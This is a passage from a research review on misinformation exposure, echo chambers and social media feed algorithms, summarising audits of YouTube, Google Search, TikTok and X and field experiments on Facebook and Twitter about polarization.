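| Exposure to extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
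| Vaccine-sceptical content consumed, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |
| Visits to untrustworthy websites, 2016 | The 20% of Americans with the most conservative information diets | 62% |

Sixteen people are too few to tell us much about heavy sharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues later studied 664,391 voters with active Twitter accounts and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the misinformation the group shared during the 2020 election. These "supersharers" were disproportionately older, female and Republican. They ranked in the 86th percentile for influence in the network and supplied nearly a quarter of the misinformation available to their followers.

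Heavy sharers also make false news look more popular than it is. According to *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, fake news made up 10% of tweets linking to a news outlet, and extremely biased news another 15%. The combined share fell from 25% to 12% after adjusting for differences in how much people tweeted.

### Is the harm in the tail?

Budak and colleagues argue that public debate overstates how much misinformation ordinary people see, partly because people quote large totals without comparing them with everything else people see. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around that election. Fake news sites make up about 0.1% of Americans' media diet when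 television is included.

Data on sharing can also overstate exposure to fake news, because people don't share a representative sample of what they read. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

The effects of a message usually fade quickly, so seeing two false stories a month is unlikely to influence people much over time. Seeing hundreds might, but people who see that many tend to already hold extreme views and seek out such material. Budak and colleagues therefore want researchers and platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

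Good evidence shows that average exposure to fake news sites is low in the United States, and French evidence is consistent with this. In *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, which covers the 2017 presidential election, people shared links to known fake stories only 4,888 times in 60 million tweets, or about once in every 12,000. Fake stories averaged 27 shares each, compared with 7 for debunking articles. The list of fake stories may have missed many.

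Budak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence. Most researchers classify whole websites as reliable or unreliable, although unreliable sites also publish true stories and reliable ones sometimes publish false ones. They usually can't see what people read inside phone apps. There is little research on countries outside the United States and Western Europe, even though platforms spend less on moderation in those countries and exposure may well be higher there. Politicians and television can also spread a false claim to far more people than see it on a fake news site.

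### Accurate stories that mislead

Fact-checkers' verdicts and lists of unreliable websites both miss stories that are accurate but leave a false impression. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated how much such stories mattered for COVID-19 vaccines. Their work complicates the argument, which Watts co-authored, that average exposure to false news is low.

"Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook" examined 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that were popular on Facebook in the United States in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion total. A single *Chicago Tribune* report about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination received about 55 million, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

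Allen and colleagues used survey experiments to estimate how much different stories lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and combined these estimates with the number of views. Flagged links lowered intentions more per view, but unflagged stories that encouraged scepticism had so many more views that their total estimated effect was 46 times as large. The estimate depends on people reacting to a story on Facebook as they do in a survey, and it covers intentions rather than actual vaccinations. Even if the true ratio were only 5, counting only flagged falsehoods would miss most of the effect.

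This makes misinformation, if the term includes misleading claims, a bigger problem than the figures for fake news sites suggest. It gives little support to the echo chamber theory, since a newspaper story with 55 million views can spread without a partisan cluster.

Clusters may still affect how people use accurate stories. Researchers matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and identified articles from reliable outlets that people who shared fake news also tended to share. These articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives found in fake news. For example, someone who believes in an invented immigrant crime wave might share accurate reports of individual crimes as proof of it.

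### Do like-minded networks make the difference?

The people who see and share the most fake news differ from others in ways that could also explain why their networks are like-minded. Grinberg and colleagues found that they were more conservative, older and more interested in political news. Brown and colleagues found that Republicans over 60 also had more like-minded networks on Twitter. Seeing and sharing fake news would therefore be correlated with having a like-minded network even if the network had no effect.

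To separate the two, researchers would need to compare people of the same party, age and interest in politics whose networks differ. Stein and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because they built the networks instead of letting people choose their contacts. But each network had only 96 people, and the messages were about social science findings, so the effect may be a different size on Twitter.

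*Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* reports that the networks that spread fake and extremely biased right-wing news were more densely connected than those that spread mainstream news. This fits Törnberg's model, which predicts that dense clusters help stories spread. But highly active people retweet more and attract more retweets, which would also make their networks dense.

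Differences between the left and right also don't fit a simple echo chamber theory. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found, in more than 500 million tweets from the 2020 election, that right-leaning users engaged more with content from across the political divide, while left-leaning users stayed more within their own networks. If isolation from opponents were the main reason people visit untrustworthy websites, the left should have visited them more, but people with conservative information diets visited them far more often in 2016.

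Li and colleagues found that attention on the right was concentrated on a small set of extreme influencers, while attention on the left was spread more widely over relatively moderate sources. Which accounts people pay attention to may therefore matter more than how many opponents they come across. However, Li and colleagues used retweet data, which leave out what people read but don't share, and did not measure whether the content was true.

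In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) combined two large panel surveys, one on the 2020 election and one on COVID-19, with tracking of participants' online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is evidence against a large effect on the typical user. It is weaker evidence about the few people who see most of the false news, and about echo chambers, since people can use a platform without being in an echo chamber on it.

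### What ranking teaches people who post

All of this assumes a fixed supply of stories. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking feeds by predicted engagement also changes that supply. People who post learn which messages the ranking rewards, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. This could happen even if no feed ever changed a reader's mind.

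The share of angry accounts could also rise without anyone learning to post angrily, if calm accounts quit more often. Suppose 100 accounts post calmly and 100 post angrily, and none of them changes style. Calm accounts get less attention, so 10% of them quit each month, compared with 2% of the angry ones. After a year, about 28 calm accounts and 78 angry ones are left, and the angry share has risen from 50% to 74%.

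If Clementson is right, an experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds would miss this effect, because participants in both groups would see posts by people who had already adapted to ranking.

There is plenty of evidence that some kinds of posts get more engagement than others. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025) analysed 51,680 political TikTok videos. Partisan videos had about 2.2 times the median views and interactions of non-partisan ones. After adjusting for views, author, music and posting time, that advantage shrank to a few per cent, so most of the raw gap came from who posted the videos and how many people saw them. With the same adjustments, toxic videos, meaning those with rude or disrespectful language, received only 2.3% more interactions than other videos. Because views depend partly on TikTok's algorithm,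 adjusting for them leaves out the algorithm's effect on how many people see a video.

Members of Congress get more likes and shares when they attack the other party. Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, studied 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of Congress. They compared each post with the same member's average, so famous members don't distort the result. Attacks on the other party received 60% more likes and 80% more retweets than average on Twitter, and 21% more likes and 86% more shares on Facebook. Posts about achievements or help for constituents did worse than average. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports that the study has since appeared in the *American Political Science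 Review*.

Attacks rose from roughly 5–10% of members' messages in the early 2010s to 15–20% by 2022. But they also increased in email newsletters, which have no likes and no ranking algorithm. The sharpest rise came in late 2016, as Democrats reacted to Donald Trump's election. Republicans attacked more after Joe Biden won. Ordinary partisan conflict therefore explains part of the trend. Kistner and colleagues say it is an open question whether politicians learn from engagement. If they do, engagement may mislead them, since people in surveys and experiments generally prefer representatives who talk about their achievements.

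Evidence on whether politicians respond to these rewards is mixed. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, found that incivility rose 23% over a decade in 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress. Members became more uncivil after their uncivil tweets earned more likes and retweets. *Trapped in a Vicious Cycle of Political Negativity and Incivility* (2025) reports that such a cycle operates only before elections.

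*Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) examined over 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and the January 6 attack on the Capitol got far more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Candidates still mostly kept to the economy and health care, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. One reason is that the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same divisive subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stay close to voters' priorities because they have to win elections.

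These findings are compatible if a candidate keeps talking about health care but does so more rudely. Politicians may also respond differently from other people who post. An anonymous account that depends on advertising revenue has no voters to answer to, so engagement should influence it more. False stories' 70% retweet advantage on Twitter gives people a reason to post them, but these studies measure anger, partisanship and choice of subject, so they don't show whether people learn to post falsehoods.

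## Audits of recommendation algorithms

Ranking by engagement directly affects which posts each user sees, and may indirectly change what people post. Audits compare what a platform shows a user with what it would have shown without the algorithm, or if the user had behaved differently. The aim is to separate the algorithm's contribution to a like-minded feed from that of the user's own choices.

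### Isolating the algorithm

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers control everything the "user" does. They might create two identical accounts, have one watch Democratic videos and the other Republican ones, and record what the platform recommends to each. Any systematic difference between the recommendations is the platform's response to those videos. But a bot that watches 400 partisan videos in a row gives the platform a much more uniform signal than most people do, and its viewing isn't influenced by friends, moods or other interests.

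*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, based paired bots on real people's viewing records from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. Each bot first watched the videos that a real person had watched, for half as long, so that YouTube's recommendations would adjust to that person's tastes. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on a recommended video.

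Suppose 8 of the next 20 videos a person watches are partisan, while a bot with the same viewing history that clicks only on recommendations gets 5. The person's own choices account for the three extra partisan videos. If the bot had got 12, the algorithm would have been recommending more partisan videos than the person wanted.

A third method uses a browser extension to record what real users see. Researchers can then compare each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The comparison is imperfect because people often follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them, so the chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm's past recommendations.

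### YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer". She worried that its recommendations led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that YouTube's recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. People's political viewing on YouTube matched their tastes across the rest of the web, which suggests that they brought those tastes to YouTube. However, the records showed only which pages people visited, not which videos YouTube had recommended to them.

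Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans saw on YouTube in 2020. Most views of extremist channels, and of "alternative" channels, which are less extreme but often lead to them, came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many subscribed to these channels or arrived through links on other websites. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for such videos, and rarely clicked on them when they did.

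The 2020 results are strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not commonly lead people down a rabbit hole of extremist videos. But YouTube did help extremist channels reach their audience, and its algorithm recommended similar content to their subscribers. Because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, these results can't show what the earlier algorithm recommended.

Bots that copied real users' viewing histories and then relied only on recommendations watched less partisan content than those users did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly.

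Other audits have added detail, but they also don't support the rabbit hole hypothesis. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) and had sock puppet accounts follow trails of recommendations. From the start to the end of the trail, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very right-wing ones. The audit did find a filter bubble, since these accounts received strongly partisan videos from the start, but it hardly deepened along the trail.

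*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, divided equally among six political groups from far left to far right. The algorithm pulled bots away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right.

Conspiracy videos are a partial exception. A 2022 *Systematic review* of YouTube research describes a study in which a program that automatically followed recommendations from videos about martial arts and tiny houses reached conspiracy videos. This shows that recommendations can lead to such videos, but not that many people follow them there. Another study found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos less and less over time, but still recommended them to people who started from one.

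### Google Search

Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) studied Google Search in a paper published in *Nature*. During the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons, they recorded the results Google showed volunteers, the results the volunteers clicked on and the other websites they visited.

The news sites people chose to visit leaned further toward their own politics than the sites Google had shown them, and were more often unreliable. If Google's ranking had caused the one-sidedness, the search results should have been at least as slanted as what people read. The results were less slanted even though they partly reflected people's choice of search terms, since someone who searches for "election fraud proof" will get different results from someone who searches for "election results".

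YouTube and Google Search both let people choose from a list, so audits of them do not settle what happens on a platform that picks the next item itself.

### TikTok

On TikTok, the "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so users have less control over what they see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, audited it from April to November 2024. Every week they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones, using false location data so that TikTok would place them in New York, Texas or Georgia. Eighteen first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels. The other three skipped this step, to imitate users with no interest in politics. All 21 then watched TikTok's recommendations for six days, for up to ten seconds a video.

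Of 567 runs, 323 lasted long enough to use, and they produced more than 280,000 recommendations. Both kinds of partisan account received more content from their own side than the neutral accounts did, so TikTok was responding to what they had watched. But Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

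Democratic accounts saw more opposing content than Republican accounts did, mostly because they saw more attacks on their own party. Videos attacking Democrats appeared at a rate of 14.2% for Democratic accounts, while videos attacking Republicans appeared at a rate of 5.8% for Republican accounts. Rates for videos supporting the other party were similar, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones. Even the content that accounts saw from their own side contained more attacks on opponents than praise for allies.

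Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether TikTok's skew arose because attacks on Democrats were more popular with everyone. They simulated feeds driven only by public measures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The real skew was much larger than the simulated one. Even on the combination of measures that most favoured Republican videos, those videos' advantage would have had to be 9.4 times as large to produce the real skew. TikTok also uses information that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch each video, and this could still account for the gap.

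The channels used to train the accounts are another possible cause. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to elected officials, while the Republican ones were mostly independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers partly by the kind of creator they watch, it might have treated the two sets of accounts differently for reasons that have little to do with party. The audit is therefore good evidence that the accounts received different content, but it can't show that TikTok favours Republicans by design. It also covers only each account's first week and only videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the distinct videos the accounts saw.

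Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had moved towards their own side over the previous year. This fits the audit, but Trump's election victory during that year could have put more favourable videos about him in everyone's feed.

Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, measured how much politics the platform showed. They ran about 200 accounts around the same election and recorded 217,064 different videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received, on average, fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 political videos per browsing session. Most of the election content came from ordinary users, not news organisations.

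Someone who sees 1.6 political videos a session and opens TikTok five times a week sees eight political videos a week. If the 11.5% means percentage points, the skew changes about one of them. It would change many more for a person who watches political videos all day.

TikTok doesn't recommend videos based only on a user's interests, so popular political videos can reach people who haven't sought them out. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) used about 200 sock-puppet accounts that followed different mixtures of lifestyle influencers and news channels, from ten influencers and two news channels to two influencers and ten news channels. Campaign posts reached every group, apparently because they were popular, but accounts that followed more news saw more of them.

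### X

X, formerly Twitter, lets users switch between an algorithmic feed and posts from the accounts they follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

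| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
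| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm showed users angrier and more partisan tweets than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed did. Users said they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithmic feed kept people on the site longer.

The figures for readers' feelings measure reactions to single tweets moments after reading. They use a different scale from the feeling thermometer, so an effect of 0.17 SD here can't be converted into years of American polarization.

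*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares users' values with those expressed in posts on X. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension and answered questions about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human ratings scored the values that posts expressed. The researchers ranked the values by importance to each user and correlated that ranking with the order of the values in the posts, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

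Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30). But when X's algorithm selected from those posts for the "For You" feed, it tended to amplify values that the user ranked lower. The correlation between people's values and the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and still negative for Democrats (−0.20).

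Epstein and colleagues think replies are the main cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and the posts Democrats replied to ran, on average, slightly against their values. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

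This could fill a feed with irritating posts. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's sensible post and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 1% chance of liking an infuriating post and a 5% chance of replying to object. If a like counts 1 point and a reply 27, the friend's post scores 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57 and the infuriating post scores 0.01 + 1.35 = 1.36. The algorithm shows the infuriating post first, although the user is much more likely to react to the friend's post. If the user replies angrily, the algorithm predicts a higher chance of a reply to the next such post.

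The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than the evidence for the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues had 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which only about 65 were replies, and they say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. The algorithm also amplified conservative values in general, such as tradition and obedience to rules, and demoted caring. This could explain part of the gap between the parties even if Democrats are no more inclined to argue.

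X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and wrote that "this is no longer true". He said that angry replies had been the biggest reason people saw "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make them angry. According to Bier, X had therefore changed the reply prediction the month before, giving it 15 times the weight if the post came from a friend, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The 2024 data predate the change, so they can't test his claim. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* disputes it, but cites only its writer's own feed.

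If Bier is right, the change may create a new problem. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so a feed that favours friends' posts should contain less provocation but more agreement.

### What people like and what provokes them

Pariser's filter bubble shows people what they like and hides the rest, as his Facebook feed hid his conservative friends. According to Epstein and colleagues, X's algorithm can promote posts that people dislike because they stop to argue with them. In Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior researcher, explains that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a sign that people want more.

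Whether a recommendation algorithm responds to a user's clicks on allies' posts or to their angry replies, its recommendations then influence the user's behaviour, as in the feedback loop that modellers study. A click on an ally's post is close to a choice, whereas an angry reply is a reaction the user might prefer not to have had. In the second case, the result is hard to attribute to either the algorithm or the user alone, because the algorithm is responding to something the user did but didn't want to encourage.

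A feed that provokes people can increase hostility even though it shows them more of the other side. The posts that draw angry replies are unlikely to be the other side's most reasonable ones, so users may come to think their opponents are worse than they are. Such a feed would also show users many views very distant from their own, and in some formal models people's opinions move away from such views.

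But a feed can provoke users and reinforce their views at the same time, since the most infuriating post about opponents may come from an ally. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's algorithm strongly amplified accounts from a user's own community and favoured emotional and toxic tweets. Epstein and colleagues examined only posts from accounts the user already followed, so the posts that conflicted with a user's values did not necessarily come from political opponents.

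One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each user's roughly 20 tweets according to their answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on readers' feelings about the two parties.

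Ranking posts by what people say they want could turn a provoking feed into an echo chamber. Epstein told 404 Media that he worries about this too, though he guesses that many people want a varied feed. Milli and colleagues had only 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been too few civil posts by political opponents for users to choose. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side.

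### From what people see to what they think

None of these audits tracked whether people's politics changed. Some used bots, which have no opinions to measure. Milli and colleagues asked participants only about their immediate reactions, and Epstein and colleagues compared posts with values that people had already reported.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes an experiment with two algorithms built from real YouTube recommendations. After each political video, participants chose the next one from four options. The slanted algorithm offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while the balanced algorithm offered two from each side. Participants could choose up to five videos in a single sitting.

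In an experiment that lasted a single sitting, slanted video recommendations had little effect on polarization. The experiment can't show what years of such recommendations would do. It also changed the options more than it changed what people watched, because they could still pick the one video from the other side. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The algorithm moved their political opinions towards more conservative positions.

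## Field experiments that change the sources people see

Audits show what content platforms show people. To learn whether like-minded content makes people more extreme, researchers have to change how much of it people see and then measure their attitudes. Some have reduced the number of posts people see from their own side, and others have added posts from the other side.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

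Nyhan and colleagues ran the most direct test from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the American presidential election. The 23,377 participants had answered a survey invitation at the top of their Facebook feeds. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook demoted all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, including non-political ones. The researchers used the strongest demotion that didn't leave some people with an almost empty feed. They reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because earlier research had linked such content to polarized attitudes, and they didn't want to risk making participants more extreme.

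Meta employees were on the research team, as they were for companion experiments on chronological feeds and reshared posts. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

| Source of posts | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

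On an average day, people in the treatment group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. More of the posts that replaced them came from sources near the political middle than from the other side, since most people follow few accounts that lean the other way. The treatment group also saw fewer posts from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation, about 1.4 a day instead of 2.0.

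Participants resisted the change a little. When the treatment group saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to react or comment. But they spent about as much time on Facebook as before, and they didn't report using more like-minded media elsewhere.

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants after the election, while the change was still in place, and measured eight main outcomes. Two were affective polarization and ideological extremity. Three were how closely people's positions on issues, opinions of groups, and votes and views of candidates matched their own side's. The last three were beliefs about election misconduct and the result, opinions of the electoral system, and respect for election norms.

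None of the eight measures changed by a statistically significant amount. For seven of them, the estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 SD in either direction. For the eighth, votes and views of candidates, the estimate was 0.056 SD. People who saw fewer like-minded posts gave slightly more partisan answers, which is the opposite of what the echo chamber theory predicts.

### How large an effect the Facebook experiment rules out

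A study may find no statistically significant effect only because it was too small to detect one, so Nyhan and colleagues calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. They could exclude effects larger than about 0.1 SD for the seven precisely measured outcomes and larger than 0.12 SD for all eight.

An effect of 0.1 SD equals nearly five years of the American trend, so limits of that size still allow a sizable effect. But the estimates are much closer to zero than those limits. An effect of 0.03 SD is about 0.8 points on the thermometer, or a year and a half of the trend. The limit for affective polarization is probably also tighter than 0.1 SD, because the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect on it as small as 0.019 SD.

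The experiment's results therefore contradict the idea that cutting like-minded content by a third would undo a decade of polarization within three months, but they can't clearly rule out that it would undo a year's worth.

Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether some groups reacted more strongly than others, comparing liberals with conservatives, moderates with people at the extremes, and people whose feeds had been very like-minded with people whose feeds had been mixed. They ran 272 tests on the main outcomes, and none was significant after they adjusted for the number of tests. If echo chambers mainly harmed the people most immersed in them, participants with the most like-minded feeds should have changed the most. Estimates for small groups are less precise, though, so the tests could have missed a modest difference.

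### Paying people to follow the other side

Other researchers added opposing sources without removing like-minded ones. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Americans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other political side. Participants didn't know in advance which side the messages would come from. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly quizzes about the tweets and identifying an animal whose picture the account had posted and then deleted.

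About 65% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans accepted the offer. A month later, Republicans in the treatment group were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those in the control group, an effect of 0.11 SD. Treated Democrats were 0.02 points more liberal than their control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The opposing tweets seem to have made Republicans more conservative without moderating either party.

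The study reports much larger effects among Republicans who paid closer attention, up to 0.60 points for those who answered every quiz question correctly. Most of this pattern is a result of arithmetic, not evidence that more exposure causes more backlash. The method assumes that the account had no effect on anyone outside the group in question, so it attributes the whole effect to that group. The estimate is therefore larger for a smaller group, even if everyone reacted in the same way. For example, 38% of the Republicans in the treatment group answered some of the quiz questions correctly but not all. Dividing the whole effect, 0.12, by 0.38 gives about 0.31, the effect that Bail and colleagues report for them.

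The 0.12 estimate is therefore the one to use, but it comes from only 542 Republicans. Its uncertainty range is roughly 0.03 to 0.21, so the true effect could be very small.

Bail and colleagues also couldn't tell what caused the shift. Participants saw more politics overall, and the liberal account may have shown Republicans more messages from women and ethnic minorities. The tweets also came from prominent people, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters. Later evidence makes a general backlash look less likely. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that "boomerang effects" were scarce, even when the news was very partisan.

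### Offering people opposing news outlets

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a gentler intervention, offering people news outlets to follow without paying them to do so. In early 2018 he recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements and randomly offered some of them up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and others up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. A control group got no offer. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts participants saw, and participants decided whether to read them.

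About half of the people offered outlets followed at least one. Among those who let Levy record their browsing, offering opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79% over the next two weeks, from a low base of 1.7 visits. People were therefore willing to read the other side's news when it appeared in their feed.

Two months later, Levy measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions such as whether people found it hard to see things from the other party's point of view. People offered opposing outlets were 0.03 SD less hostile than people offered like-minded ones. Among those who followed an outlet, the difference was 0.06 SD. On the thermometer alone, where the statistical evidence is weaker, the difference was 0.58 points among people offered outlets, or about one year of the American trend, and 0.96 points among those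 who followed one, or nearly two years.

Opinions on issues and political figures did not change. The estimated effect was 0.005 SD, and Levy could rule out an effect larger than 0.8% of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

He suggests that people learned some of the other side's reasons but didn't find them important enough to change their minds. For example, someone might come to see why conservatives worry about a policy's cost and still support the policy. Participants didn't become noticeably better informed or come to see the other party as less extreme, so those explanations fit less well.

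About half of the participants took the final survey, and the control group was more likely to take it. Levy therefore relies on comparing the two groups that received offers, which lost participants at the same rate.

Levy's data also help separate the effect of the feed from people's choice of what to read. Within the control group, people with more like-minded news in their feeds were more hostile to the other party. The effect he estimated from the random offers was only 26% to 34% as large as that correlation would imply. Applied to the invented 24-point gap between readers of like-minded and mixed feeds, 6 to 8 points would come from the feed and the rest from differences in who chose each kind. The estimate is imprecise, but surveys alone can't separate the two.

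Facebook's algorithm also limited how much people saw from opposing outlets. Offering people like-minded outlets to follow added 64 of those outlets' posts to their feeds in two weeks, while offering opposing outlets added only 31. People were a little less likely to follow opposing outlets, but the biggest reason for the gap was that the algorithm showed fewer posts from the ones they did follow. The algorithm may have been responding to what people clicked on, in which case users helped create this filter bubble.

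Levy estimated from his results that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would shrink the thermometer gap by 3.94 points. If Facebook showed people the mix of news they already read elsewhere, the gap would shrink by only 0.24 to 0.62 points. Most of the potential effect therefore comes from how one-sided people's news is in general, and only a little from what Facebook adds.

### Why opposing views hardened some people and softened others

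The two experiments mostly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Bail and colleagues measured policy views, while the drop in hostility that Levy found was in feelings about the parties. Someone could become more conservative on taxes and still dislike Democrats a little less. The results conflict directly only on policy, where Bail and colleagues found a small shift among Republicans and Levy found none in a much larger sample. Levy also checked whether people had moved away from the side whose outlets he offered them, and didn't find a pattern.

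The study designs could explain the remaining difference in results. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points to the type of source, since Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders and Levy used news outlets. People probably find a senator's attack on their own party more annoying than a slanted news report.

Levy thinks payment also mattered. Bail and colleagues paid people to keep following the account, asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking algorithm and tested them every week. A conservative who strongly dislikes MSNBC would have ignored Levy's offer, but might have tolerated liberal tweets for $11. Paid exposure includes the people most likely to react badly, whereas Levy's results mostly describe people who were willing to look. This difference matters for platforms that want to show users more opposing content. Suggesting outlets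 to follow resembles Levy's experiment, while inserting opposing posts into everyone's feed is closer to the paid one.

Backlash may also be temporary. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, assigned 4,720 people in Türkiye either to a control group or to follow a news outlet for seven months, usually one from the other political side. After four months, government opponents who followed pro-government outlets had become somewhat more negative about the ruling party. By the end they had become more positive about it, and were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they would vote for it. Government supporters who followed anti-government outlets became 6 points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party.

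### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues, Bail and colleagues, and Levy changed the sources people saw on platforms they already used. Naijia Liu and colleagues built their own video site for the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They compared slanted recommendations, mostly from the same side as the last video, with balanced ones.

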